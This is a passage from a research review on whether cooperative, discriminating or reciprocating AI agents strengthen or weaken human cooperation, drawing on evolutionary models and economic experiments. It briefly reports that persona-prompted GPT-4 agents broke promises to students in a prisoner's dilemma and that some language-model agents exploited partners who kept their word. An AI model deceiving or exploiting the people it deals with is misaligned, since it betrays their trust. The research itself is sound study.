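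Players using win-stay, lose-shift end up exploiting unconditional cooperators. They repeat a move that earned T or R and change one that earned P or S. This rule did better than tit-for-tat in the simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993). Two players using it recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection. But a player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns T, and so keeps defecting until the next mistake. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less and cannot drift into the population. In the 2007 calculations of Imhof and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift prevails whenever b/c is above 2, if tit-for-tat is also available.

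However, this rule cooperates with a constant defector every other round. If people use it in very long relationships, defecting earns a higher payoff than following it once always-cooperating machines exceed a share of 1 − c/(b − c) of the population. With c = 1, that share is half when b = 3 and three quarters when b = 5. Below it, people cooperate with one another and defect against the machines about half the time.

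In *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) consider the opposite remedy, in which unconditional cooperators change when defectors appear. In their model, all 100 players start as unconditional cooperators, then one switches to constant defection. While any defectors remain, the offspring of unconditional cooperators sometimes adopt a rescue strategy. Of the 16 simplest rules that depend only on the previous round, tit-for-tat worked best. Its weakness under errors helps, because tit-for-tat players do badly against one another and so die out once the defectors are gone.

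In the version for an infinite population, unconditional cooperators turn into tit-for-tat players at a constant rate. If the rate is high enough, defectors disappear from any starting mixture. With b = 5 and c = 1, the model's formula allows unconditional cooperators to make up at most 78% of a stable population without defectors, so at least 22% must play tit-for-tat. Machines that always cooperate could make up the 78%, but the tit-for-tat players would have to be people or machines of another kind.

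## Machines that cooperate only with cooperators

The discriminating machine that Booker and colleagues model can withhold help from a defector in a single meeting, whereas a tit-for-tat player can do so only if the two meet again. The machine gives defectors no benefit, but it also gives them no example of cooperation, so whether it does better than a machine that always cooperates depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs.

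### How many machines it takes

In a well-mixed donation game, an adaptive cooperator pays c in every meeting and receives b from every machine and every human cooperator. An adaptive defector pays nothing and receives b only from human cooperators. Their average payoffs are

π_C = (1 − α)xb + αb − c

π_D = (1 − α)xb,

so cooperators lead by

π_C − π_D = αb − c.

Cooperation spreads when the machine share α is greater than c/b. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5 at b = 2 (one machine per person) and 0.2 at b = 5 (one machine for every four people).

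This threshold depends on b, unlike the one for machines that always cooperate. Discriminating machines give the benefit b only to people who cooperate, so fewer machines are needed when b is larger.

The lead doesn't depend on x, so in a large population cooperation either spreads to everyone or dies out, and selection strength affects only the speed. But someone has to cooperate first, because if every person defects, the machines defect too and there is no cooperator to copy.

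In other prisoner's dilemmas the lead changes with x. Booker and colleagues' equation for it comes to

α(R − P) − (1 − α)[x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)].

With Guo and colleagues' payoffs (greed 0.3, fear 0.2), if the machine share is above 0.23, cooperators do better than defectors no matter how many people cooperate. If it is below 0.17, they never do. At a share of 0.2, cooperators do better only while fewer than half of people cooperate, so the population settles with half of people cooperating.

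Too few discriminating machines can leave people worse off than the same number of machines that always cooperate. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that people respond only to payoffs and copy only one another. At a machine share of 0.2, people all defect, whichever kind of machine is present. They earn nothing if the machines discriminate and 0.6 per meeting if the machines always cooperate. At a share of 0.4, discriminating machines lead everyone to cooperate and people earn 2 per meeting, compared with 1.2 if the machines always cooperate. At both shares, the owner of a discriminating machine does better than the owner of one that always cooperates, because the discriminating machine never incurs c without receiving b.

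### What recognition errors do to the threshold

Suppose the machine misreads its partner with probability ε and then makes the wrong move. A cooperator now gets b from a machine with probability 1 − ε, and a defector gets it with probability ε. The cooperators' lead becomes

αb(1 − 2ε) − c.

At b = 5, an error rate of 10% raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25, and an error rate of 20% raises it to 0.33. At an error rate of 40%, no number of machines is enough. At b = 2, this happens once the error rate reaches 25%. In general, the machine has to be right more than (1 + c/b)/2 of the time.

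The machine can err by refusing a cooperator or by helping a defector. If it refuses cooperators with probability f and helps defectors with probability h, cooperators' lead over defectors is αb(1 − f − h) − c, so equal increases in f and h weaken the incentive to cooperate by the same amount. The machine's owner bears the loss when it helps a defector, and the cooperator bears it when the machine refuses to help.

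All the results in Booker and colleagues' preprint assume perfect recognition. The preprint refers to an appendix on imperfect recognition, but none of its appendices covers the topic. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* makes the same assumption and calls it an idealisation. It lists signals a machine could use, such as past actions, displayed emotions, personality traits and reputation scores, and leaves the effect of misjudgements to future work.

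### Discriminating machines against machines that always cooperate

Booker and colleagues compared the two kinds of machine in a population of 100 people, varying the number of machines, the benefit b and the selection strength β. People copied one another by pairwise comparison and very rarely switched strategies at random. The outcome was the long-run share of time that the population spent cooperating.

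At β = 0.1, machines that always cooperate produced much more cooperation than discriminating machines, even when there were fewer of them. At high β, discriminating machines did better. Zimmaro and colleagues report the same pattern in the journal version.

According to the preprint's formulas, with b = 2 and c = 1, it takes three always-cooperating machines at β = 0.1, 58 at β = 1 and more than 5,000 at β = 5 for cooperation to prevail more than half of the time. It takes 102 discriminating machines, whatever β is.

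In a large population, the two thresholds have simple forms. Machines that always cooperate bring everyone to cooperate if α is greater than 1 − exp(−βc), and discriminating machines do so if α is greater than c/b. The two kinds are equally effective when

1 − exp(−βc) = c/b, or β = (1/c) × ln(b / (b − c)).

For c = 1, this gives β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when b = 2 and β ≈ 0.22 when b = 5. The table shows roughly how many machines of each kind are needed per 100 people when c = 1.

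| β | Always cooperate (any b) | Discriminate, b = 2 | Discriminate, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.69 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | over 14,000 | 100 | 25 |

A discriminating machine rewards people for cooperating but doesn't set an example for them to copy. Below the crossing point, people copy one another almost regardless of earnings, so a visible cooperator influences them more than a reward does. Above it, they mostly ignore a cooperator who earns less than they do, and the reward has more effect.

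The formulas for 100 people give a higher crossing point for b = 2, about 1.36. They treat the population as always wholly cooperative or wholly defecting. This makes machines that always cooperate look better than they are, because a large population with too few of these machines can stay at partial cooperation for a very long time.

Experiments with people by Traulsen and colleagues and by Grujić and Lenaerts gave rough values of 0.85 and 0.26 for selection strength times the payoff difference. If that difference is c, the two values lie on either side of 0.69, so at b = 2 the evidence does not favour either kind of machine. At b = 5 both values are above 0.22, so fewer discriminating machines than unconditional cooperators would be needed. This holds even if people copy machines as readily as they copy one another, and the case for discriminating machines is stronger if they don't.

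Another weakness of discriminating machines is that they work slowly when β is low. With b = 2, a machine share of 0.6 and β = 0.1, they take about 550 updates per person to raise cooperation from 50% to 90%, while machines that always cooperate take about six. In a small population, chance can easily reverse the weak trend that discriminating machines create.

A machine could also do some of both, by helping defectors with probability g. Defectors then see it cooperate some of the time, and cooperators still get more from it. Adding this to the flows between cooperation and defection gives the following condition for everyone to cooperate:

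β[αb(1 − g) − c] + ln(1 + gα/(1 − α)) > 0.

Setting g to 0 or 1 gives the two thresholds above. Where these thresholds cross for b = 2, both kinds of machine need a share of 0.5. A machine that helps about 40% of defectors needs 0.47, so combining the two approaches lowers the required share only slightly.

### The same idea in bargaining and in groups

In the bargaining game of *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, a discriminating AI proposer offers half to responders who would reject anything less and a tenth to those who would accept that. Human responders learn to hold out for a fair offer because they earn more by doing so, and stingy human proposers then lose money when responders reject their offers.

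At β = 100, about eight of these machines were enough to make fairness the norm among 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Achieving the same result with machines that always reject low offers took 58.

When the payoffs varied, the discriminating proposers led to almost complete fairness in about 50% of the settings tested, compared with about 88% for the unconditional machines. But the comparison favored the unconditional machines, because their tests combined up to 100 proposers with up to 100 responders, while the discriminating machines were only proposers.

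Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated a game played in groups of five. Each member can put 1 into a common pot, which the game multiplies by r and shares equally among all five. A contributor gets back r/5 of their own contribution, so withholding earns more whenever r is below 5. The simulations replaced some of each player's four partners with machines and let a population of 1,024 players evolve for 10,000 generations.

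Machines that always contributed left the threshold at r = 5. When players could set the machines' behaviour, they made the machines contribute but kept withholding their own contributions, and the threshold stayed at 5. Michigan State University's press release about the research, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes this second policy as making things worse, but in the paper it left the threshold unchanged.

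The threshold fell only when the machines copied the player. If a fraction ρ of a player's k partners are machines that copy, a player who starts contributing adds 1 + ρk contributions to the pot and pays for only one of them. Contributing therefore pays when

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1).

With four partners, half of them machines, the threshold drops from 5 to 1.67.

That figure is probably too optimistic for real groups. In the simulations, the game counts only one player's payoff at a time, and every machine copies that player. A real group of three people and two machines has three people to copy. If each machine copied one of them at random, a person who started contributing would add 1.67 contributions on average, and the threshold would be 3. Hintze and Adami also assume that machines observe and copy without error, though they note that noise is inevitable in practice.

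### Reputation as a substitute for foresight

A machine that can't predict what a stranger will do may still have information about how the stranger has treated others. Helping people because they have helped others is called indirect reciprocity. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) models it in a population of 100 that plays the donation game. In each game, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. An observer then judges the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the judgment.

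Adaptive players can always cooperate, always defect, or discriminate, which here means helping only people with a good reputation. They can copy strategies from one another or from the machines, which have one fixed strategy. Observers follow one of four social norms, which differ in how observers should judge a donor who meets someone with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
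|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

In the main case, b = 2 and c = 1. Players make the wrong move 1% of the time, observers record the wrong verdict 1% of the time, and players misperceive a reputation 1% of the time. Without machines, defection prevails under every norm.

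Pires and Santos found that a discriminating machine share of about 0.05 was enough to bring almost the whole population to cooperate under simple standing and stern judging. When b was only 1.1, it took about 0.15. Under image score, cooperation peaked at a small machine share and then declined slightly as the share grew. Under shunning, the machines had little effect.

These shares are far below the c/b threshold, which is 0.5 for b = 2. Fewer machines are needed because people in this model can learn to discriminate. In Booker and colleagues' model, only machines withhold help from defectors, so there must be enough of them to make defecting unprofitable on their own. Here, a few machines are enough to favour people who discriminate, who then withhold help from defectors too. When Pires and Santos prevented people from copying machines, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern,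 so it comes partly from payoffs and partly from people copying machines.

Defectors exploited machines that always cooperate, and cooperation among the adaptive players stayed largely unchanged. But even a small share of machines that always defect destroyed whatever cooperation existed, under every norm and even when the benefit was high.

Pires and Santos then held the reputations of the discriminating machines constant. Machines that everyone always judged good raised cooperation sharply under all four norms, including shunning. Under shunning, a person can earn a good reputation only by helping someone who already has one, so once good reputations become rare, hardly anyone can regain one. Machines that always count as good solve this problem because people can always earn a good reputation by helping them.

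A few machines that everyone always judged bad raised cooperation under the other three norms, but cooperation fell as their numbers grew. Discriminating machines with bad reputations refuse to help one another, which lowers reputations in general. At b = 5, people already cooperated fairly often without machines under simple standing and stern judging, and adding the machines reduced cooperation under stern judging.

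### How generous machines lose their good name

The table of norms also shows that a machine that helps everyone keeps a good reputation under image score and simple standing, apart from errors. Under shunning and stern judging, its reputation becomes bad each time it helps someone with a bad reputation. If half the population has a bad reputation, the machine has one about half of the time. During that time, people who discriminate refuse to help it, and anyone who does help it gets a bad reputation too.

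Some experimental evidence suggests that people react this way to generous machines. In the first study of *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, artificial agents belonging to a participant's group helped members of another group. Participants withdrew cooperation from these agents rather than imitating them. In a second study, the agents adapted their behaviour to stay on good terms with both groups. Participants still didn't imitate the agents, but they didn't withdraw cooperation from them either. In both studies, favouritism towards one's own group fell because people returned favours.

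People may also judge conduct towards machines more leniently. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to give a token to a recipient, human or bot, after seeing whether the recipient had given to a third party. Participants gave to 16% of people who had refused a human and to 22% of people who had refused a bot, although most people who had refused a bot still received nothing. Participants gave to only 11% or 12% of bots that had refused, and it made no difference whether the bot had refused a human or another bot. The models apply one norm to everybody, but a machine that withholds help from defectors may lose more goodwill than a person who does the same.

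### An agent that infers whom to help

A binary reputation reflects only the latest verdict. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that instead works out what kind of player it is dealing with from everything it has seen. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by p, its estimate of the probability that the other player follows the same rule. Helping costs c and gives the other player b, so the agent helps when pb is greater than c, or

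p > c/b.

The estimate starts at 0.5, so the agent helps a stranger if b is more than twice c. The agent then updates its estimate after every action it sees, taking into account what the other player had reason to believe. If Bob uses this rule and Alice refuses to help him, he concludes that she is probably selfish. But if he had refused her first, her refusal might be retaliation, so he still thinks she could be a reciprocator like him. If she helps him after he has refused her, he concludes that she is an unconditional altruist.

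The agent values only players of its own type, so it stops helping any player it identifies as an unconditional altruist. A machine that always cooperates would eventually lose the agent's help, much as it loses its good reputation under stern judging. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator".

The Bayesian Reciprocator played in populations of ten that also contained selfish players and altruists, where successful types spread by copying. Each interaction had different costs, benefits and options. When pairs met for three rounds or more, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine rounds, it beat selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were accidents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simpler strategies such as tit-for-tat stopped working once accidents exceeded 10%.

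The agent also spread when players met only once, provided that enough others were watching. In that setting, it still did so when more than 20% of actions were accidental, but failed once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions. Everyone sees the same accident, so they can all discount it. A misperception leaves players with different beliefs about someone while they assume that they agree, so a refusal to cooperate that one player thinks is justified looks selfish to another.

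Simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that this way of choosing partners can spread because it succeeds. The simulations do not include fixed machines, so they give no threshold to compare with c/b.

### What it costs to be selective

Unlike a machine that helps everyone, a selective machine has to judge others, and it can judge wrongly. Pires and Santos found that under simple standing and stern judging, cooperation with discriminating machines persisted until errors in recording or reading reputations were quite frequent, then dropped sharply. Under image score and shunning, an error rate of only 1% had noticeable effects.

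These tests still assume that everyone shares the same verdict on each person, even when it is mistaken. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues in which the norms that best support cooperation can become unstable when observers judge privately and their opinions diverge. Machines that all consulted one shared record would avoid that disagreement, but they would also all act on any mistake in the record.

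Talk may also keep opinions aligned. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents play a donation game in which no two agents meet twice and gossip is public. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, gossip in natural language can sustain cooperation in this game if agents read one another's messages before they act.

Gossip can also mislead. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment in which people acted on third-party reports even when these were unreliable. Once machines reward a good reputation, defectors have a reason to fake one. Suppose a defector can pass as a cooperator at a cost of k per meeting. Faking beats cooperating whenever k is below c, however many machines there are, and it beats defecting openly once αb exceeds k. So adding more machines strengthens the incentive to fake as well as the incentive to cooperate. Preventing this requires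 making k large, for example by basing reputations on actions that are hard to stage.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and the machine share is 0.3, so a cooperator's average payoff is 0.5 higher than a defector's. If the machines wrongly refuse 40% of cooperators from one group, a cooperator from that group receives an average of 0.9 per meeting from machines instead of 1.5, and their payoff falls to 0.1 below a defector's. If members of the group mostly copy one another, they will come to defect, and the machines' refusals will look justified. A machine that learned from these results would not correct its error.

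Pires and Santos raise ethical doubts about autonomous systems that decide which conduct is acceptable. They distinguish a machine that declines to help from one that actively defects, although declining and defecting are the same move in the donation game. Neither machine gives up any of its own payoff to punish others. They also warn that the success of machines with a fixed good reputation does not justify trusting AI uncritically.

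## How people treat machines that always cooperate

In the models, people who meet a machine that always cooperates either exploit it or copy it, depending on how strongly earnings influence their choices. Real people often cooperate with strangers even when defecting would pay more, and they might do the same with a machine. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play the same kinds of games with computer partners.

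The experiments mainly test whether fewer people cooperate, which is one of the three meanings of "undermines cooperation". How much defectors earn, and how far ahead of cooperators they are, depends largely on the payoffs the experimenters choose. Most experiments measure only whether people cooperate with the machine. In the models, an adaptive player treats machines and people alike, but a real person can exploit a machine and still be generous to other people.

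These experiments last from a single round to a few dozen, and participants seldom see what others earn, so they usually can't copy whoever exploits the machines best. The results show how people first respond to a cooperative machine, not how behavior evolves in a population, and the habits that would spread over years may differ.

### Exploiting a machine that has already cooperated

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans were more willing to exploit a cooperative AI than a cooperative human. They called this "algorithm exploitation". In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. Each participant played one game, once, with another person or with an AI, and earned money for the points they won.

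In the prisoner's dilemma, 36% of the Americans cooperated with the AI and 49% with a human. In Japan, the figures were 42% and 41%. The experimenters set the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same role, rather than always, and told participants that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as people do. Someone might have defected only out of fear that the AI would defect too.

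The experiment's other game, the trust game, removes that doubt because the second player chooses knowing that the first has cooperated. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either shares, so that both get 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Among the Americans, 75% shared with a human and 34% with an AI. In Japan, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a gap that could be due to chance.

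The Americans exploited the AI even though 83% of those in the second role had predicted that it would cooperate. Those in the first role trusted an AI about as often as a human (78% and 74%). In the models' terms, the Americans who defected did so out of greed, not fear. A machine that always trusted its partner would have scored about 24 points per game with the Americans and 39 with the Japanese participants. It could have had 30 by ending the game at once.

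Participants who had exploited an AI also rated how guilty they felt, from 0 to 6. The average was 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

The Japanese result is only limited evidence that people there treat machines and humans alike. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The contrast between Japan and the United States was clear in the trust game but uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese sessions took place in mid-2021 and the American ones earlier, so none of the participants had yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

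### Cooperative, fair and selfish agents

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that can talk could avoid it. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Students never met the same partner twice, so they had no reason to fear retaliation. Before choosing in each round, the two partners sent each other two messages.

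Some students played with other students and the rest with agents that ran on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents aimed only to raise their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint one, with a slight preference for their own. The instructions never told an agent which move to make, but the cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, so they closely match the machines in the models that always cooperate.

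Half of the students knew from the start whether they were playing with humans or "intelligent machines". The other half knew only that a partner could be either. Each half had 144 students for each kind of partner. The results below come from the half who knew.

Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations, well within chance (p = 0.3). Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with humans, by 0.52 standard deviations, and less still with the selfish agents, by 0.97. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen student who played with humans would have cooperated more often than one who played with cooperative agents about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For selfish agents, the figure is about 73%.

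Students took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they rated them more trustworthy, likable, cooperative and fair than human partners, and rated their messages as better written than those of the fair agents. Dislike or distrust therefore does not explain why the cooperative agents failed.

Students often agreed in messages to cooperate and then defected, whatever kind of partner they had. They broke these agreements more often with cooperative agents than with fair agents, and more often with fair agents than with other students. The fair agents partly made up for this by reaching more agreements.

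Fair agents sometimes broke promises too. If cooperative agents broke almost none, the published effect sizes imply that fair agents broke about one in ten and selfish agents about seven in ten. Across all the agents, students' cooperation rose at first as agents broke more promises, then fell steeply. If the fitted curve is an ordinary logistic one, it peaks at about 18% of promises broken, where the odds that a student cooperates are about a quarter higher than with an agent that breaks none.

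Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents behaved most like people, who will cooperate without a selfish reason but are ready to stop if others don't do the same. The students' beliefs about one another fit this account. At the end, the researchers paid them for correctly guessing how often other participants in the same treatment had cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those who had played with humans. Students who had played with cooperative agents were split. Some thought that others would return the agents' generosity, and some thought that others would exploit it. Students' beliefs about other participants predicted their own cooperation better than any of their opinions about the agents did.

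This explanation is less secure than the main result. Each student met only one kind of partner, so the comparison between personas is a real experiment, and it shows that the persona mattered. But the link with broken promises is a correlation. Fair agents mostly broke promises to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, so they may have done so when a student's messages looked unreliable. In that case, the student's behaviour would have caused the broken promises. The personas also changed what the agents wrote, as well as how often they defected.

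All the agents that played with people ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Wang and colleagues found that agents with the same personas behaved similarly on three other models, but they tested those models only in simulations without people. The participants came from one country, were nearly all students, and had an average age of 20.

The results were much the same among students who didn't know whether their partners were machines. The cooperative agents must therefore have done worse at least partly because of how they behaved.

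### Playing the same machine again and again

When the same two players meet repeatedly, people have more time to learn that a machine never retaliates. Harrell and Traeger had 4,171 American participants play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner. They told about half that the partner was a bot and the rest that it was another participant. The partner was always a program using one of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit-for-tat), so a "human" and a "bot" with the same strategy behaved identically.

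Believing that the partner was a bot lowered the odds of cooperating to 0.35 times their level with a supposed human in the first study, and to 0.52 times in the second. The odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so an odds ratio of 0.5 would take a 50% chance of cooperating to 33%.

Over the rounds, people's cooperation with a bot that always cooperated also declined relative to their cooperation with a supposed human who did exactly the same. Both studies found this, with odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.77 for the trend. The models would predict that players cooperate less as they learn that a partner never retaliates, but they would predict this for a human partner too.

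Yet most participants behaved very differently from the models' pure defectors. They cooperated more with partners that always cooperated than with partners that chose at random, and in the first study this difference held in every round. Defecting against a partner that always cooperates earns more in every round and has no later cost, so the people who kept cooperating gave up money.

The table compares always-cooperating and tit-for-tat partners. Each figure is an odds ratio relative to a partner that chose at random. The second row covers ten more rounds that participants then played with a real person.

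| Cooperation with | Study 1, first partner always cooperated | Study 1, first partner played tit-for-tat | Study 2, first partner always cooperated | Study 2, first partner played tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first partner | 2.34 | 2.53 | 2.62 | 3.99 |
| The next partner, a real person | 1.86 | 3.11 | 1.60 | 1.93 |

Tit-for-tat does better than always cooperating in all four comparisons, as one would expect if some people cooperate only to avoid retaliation. But the margins of error overlap in each, and in the first study the two strategies did almost equally well while people played with their first partner. Being able to retaliate seems to help a machine, but less than in the models.

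Retaliation also didn't protect a bot from the machine penalty. In the second study, people cooperated less with a bot that played tit-for-tat than with a supposed human who did. But by the later rounds, they cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same, perhaps because they were trying to coax the bot into cooperating.

A simpler reason for cooperating less with bots is that a bot has no use for money. Harrell and Traeger told participants nothing about where a bot's winnings went. In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) put bots that always cooperate into one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and varied what participants knew about them. People responded positively to the bots, but cooperated much less once they learned that the bots could gain nothing from it. The paper's explanation is that people lean towards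 helping others, but not strongly enough to always pass up a profit.

So whether people give something back may depend on who they think gains or loses through the machine. A shop's chatbot spends somebody's money, and a customer who realises this might treat it more like a person. The experiments above don't settle this, but Harrell and Traeger cite earlier work in which people cooperated less with a bot even when its earnings went to another participant.

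Conversation may matter more than any of this. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Without any chat, they cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and talking before every round raised it to 85%. When players talked before every round, those playing with other people cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those playing with the chatbot. That gap was on the edge of statistical significance and had faded by the last few games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the machine.

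GPT-5.2 cooperated conditionally, which may explain why this result differs from the Chinese experiment, in which students talked with cooperative agents and exploited them anyway. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, seldom defected first, and mostly played tit-for-tat, though it punished defections for longer than people did. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so partners played five rounds on average. With the payoffs in this experiment (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0), a person playing against a tit-for-tat partner could expect 150 points per game by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting. If the chatbot had cooperated unconditionally, always defecting would have earned 185.

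Unlike the students in China, people in this experiment therefore had a selfish reason to cooperate. Many of the participants who could talk to the chatbot in every round looked like unconditional cooperators, but their partner would have punished them for stopping. The experiment had no group of people who played one another without talking, so it can't show whether there was a machine penalty when nobody could chat.

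### What people carry over to the next person

The models' main claim depends less on whether people exploit a machine than on whether they then treat one another worse. The second half of Harrell and Traeger's experiment tests this second effect directly. After ten rounds with the programmed partner, each participant played ten more with a partner they knew was a real person.

Participants whose first partner had always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person (second row of the table). But participants who had played with a bot of any kind were less cooperative with the next person than those who thought they had played with a human. After accounting for how each participant had behaved with the first partner, the odds ratio for having played with a bot was 0.48 in the first study and 0.74 in the second.

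The studies found no interaction between the two effects, so multiplying them gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. In the second study, participants who had interacted with an always-cooperating bot had odds of cooperating about 0.74 × 1.60 = 1.18 times those of participants who had interacted with a supposed human who chose at random. In the first study, the figure was 0.48 × 1.86, or about 0.89. Compared with a supposed human who always cooperated, the bot lowered the odds in both studies, to 0.74 times in the second and 0.48 times in the first.

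Whether a generous bot makes people kinder to one another depends on whom it replaces. The next person they deal with fares worse if the bot replaced a generous person, and about the same or slightly better if it replaced someone erratic. The studies had no group that skipped the first ten rounds, so they can't show whether meeting a generous bot is better or worse than meeting nobody.

The second study is the better guide, because the first had two weaknesses. The first study paired people whose earlier partners had behaved alike, so two people who had both met a generous partner could reinforce each other's generosity. People who had met a bot were also more inclined to suspect that their next partner wasn't a real person. In the second study, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their history, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

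The benefits of a generous first partner also faded quickly in the second study. People whose first partner always cooperated began by cooperating more than people whose first partner had chosen at random, but this difference was gone by the third round. For people whose first partner played tit-for-tat, it was gone by the fifth. People whose first partner always defected started out as cooperative as the others, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less, and this effect lasted.

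Harrell and Traeger think lower empathy explains part of the harm from bots. Participants who expected to play with a bot reported less compassion for it and made less effort to see its point of view, and those who reported less empathy with the first partner cooperated less with the second. Accounting for empathy moved the odds ratio for having met a bot from 0.74 to 0.82, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The bots were simple programs that appeared as a picture of a robot and couldn't speak, so a fluent chatbot might arouse more empathy and do less harm.

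### Always-cooperating machines in groups

In a group, a machine that always cooperates helps several people at once, and they may not know that it did. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four players.

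A player gets back only 0.375 for each token they contribute. A bot that always contributes all its tokens adds 37.5 to each person's income each round, whatever that person does. As in the well-mixed donation game, the bot raises everyone's earnings but does not change the advantage of withholding tokens.

The 236 people in the final sample contributed similar amounts whether the bot always contributed, never contributed or matched the group's previous average. Their contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to 30 or 40. Groups with an always-contributing bot tended to give slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calling the bot a human or an AI made no significant difference either, and the researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than about 5 tokens.

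Participants saw only the group's total, which combined the bot's contribution with those of two other people, so they couldn't tell which player had been generous. The analysis compared bots after adjusting for what the others had given in the previous round. A generous bot affects that figure, so the adjustment may also have hidden some of the bot's influence. The analysis also treated the people in a group as independent, although they were reacting to the same total, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

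Other experiments have given mixed results. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) concludes that bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation when people don't know they are bots, particularly if the bots are spread through a network and don't share the same neighbours. When people can identify the bots, mixed groups do no better than all-human ones. In one experiment, participants knew there were bots but not which players they were. The bots' neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation across the whole network did not change significantly.

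Knowing about the bots may also make people less helpful in general. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports experiments in which people gave less help when they knew their network included bots, mainly because they thought bots deserved it less. They also rewarded a bot with a good record less than a person with the same record. A machine that helps everyone may therefore get little help back, even from people who normally reward generosity.

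Shirado and Christakis tested hidden bots over a longer period. They placed people in networks of 16 for 30 rounds, with an average of between four and five human neighbours each. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep the money. Some networks also had 16 bots, one attached to each person. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so nobody could exploit the bot without also withholding help from human neighbours.

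Without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36%. Adding bots that always cooperated made no material difference, and neither did adding bots that played tit-for-tat. Each bot was only one neighbour among five or six, which may be why neither kind had much effect. There was no sign that the always-cooperating bots speeded up the decline.

The bots had much larger effects when they also changed who was connected to whom. In three further treatments, bots that always cooperated offered their human neighbour the chance to make or break a tie with another person. When the bots offered only new ties with people who had cooperated, cooperation dropped from 70% to 32%, because defectors gained more cooperators to exploit. When they picked the other person at random, cooperation stayed at about 68%. When they offered to cut ties with neighbours who had defected, cooperation rose from 60% to 79%.

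Each treatment included only eight networks, but the difference between treatments is large. The bots that helped people drop defectors worked just as well when the experimenters told people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. In a separate test, a single bot with five ties raised cooperation in a group of 16. It replaced its ties to defectors with ties to cooperators, suggested that cooperators drop any neighbour who had defected, and introduced them to other cooperators once they had no such neighbours.

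In the main experiment, only the bots that encouraged people to leave defectors helped cooperators cluster. As the clusters grew, cooperators came to earn more than defectors, which didn't happen in any other treatment.

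## Whether deployed AI agents should cooperate unconditionally

A company that deploys an AI agent has to decide how the agent responds when someone takes advantage of it, or leave that to the language model. In evolutionary models the response is built in, and most experiments compare a few rules that researchers chose in advance. Language-model agents have their own tendencies, which vary with their instructions and the model version. In recent tests, few of them cooperated with everyone, and some exploited partners who kept their word.

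### How language-model agents behave

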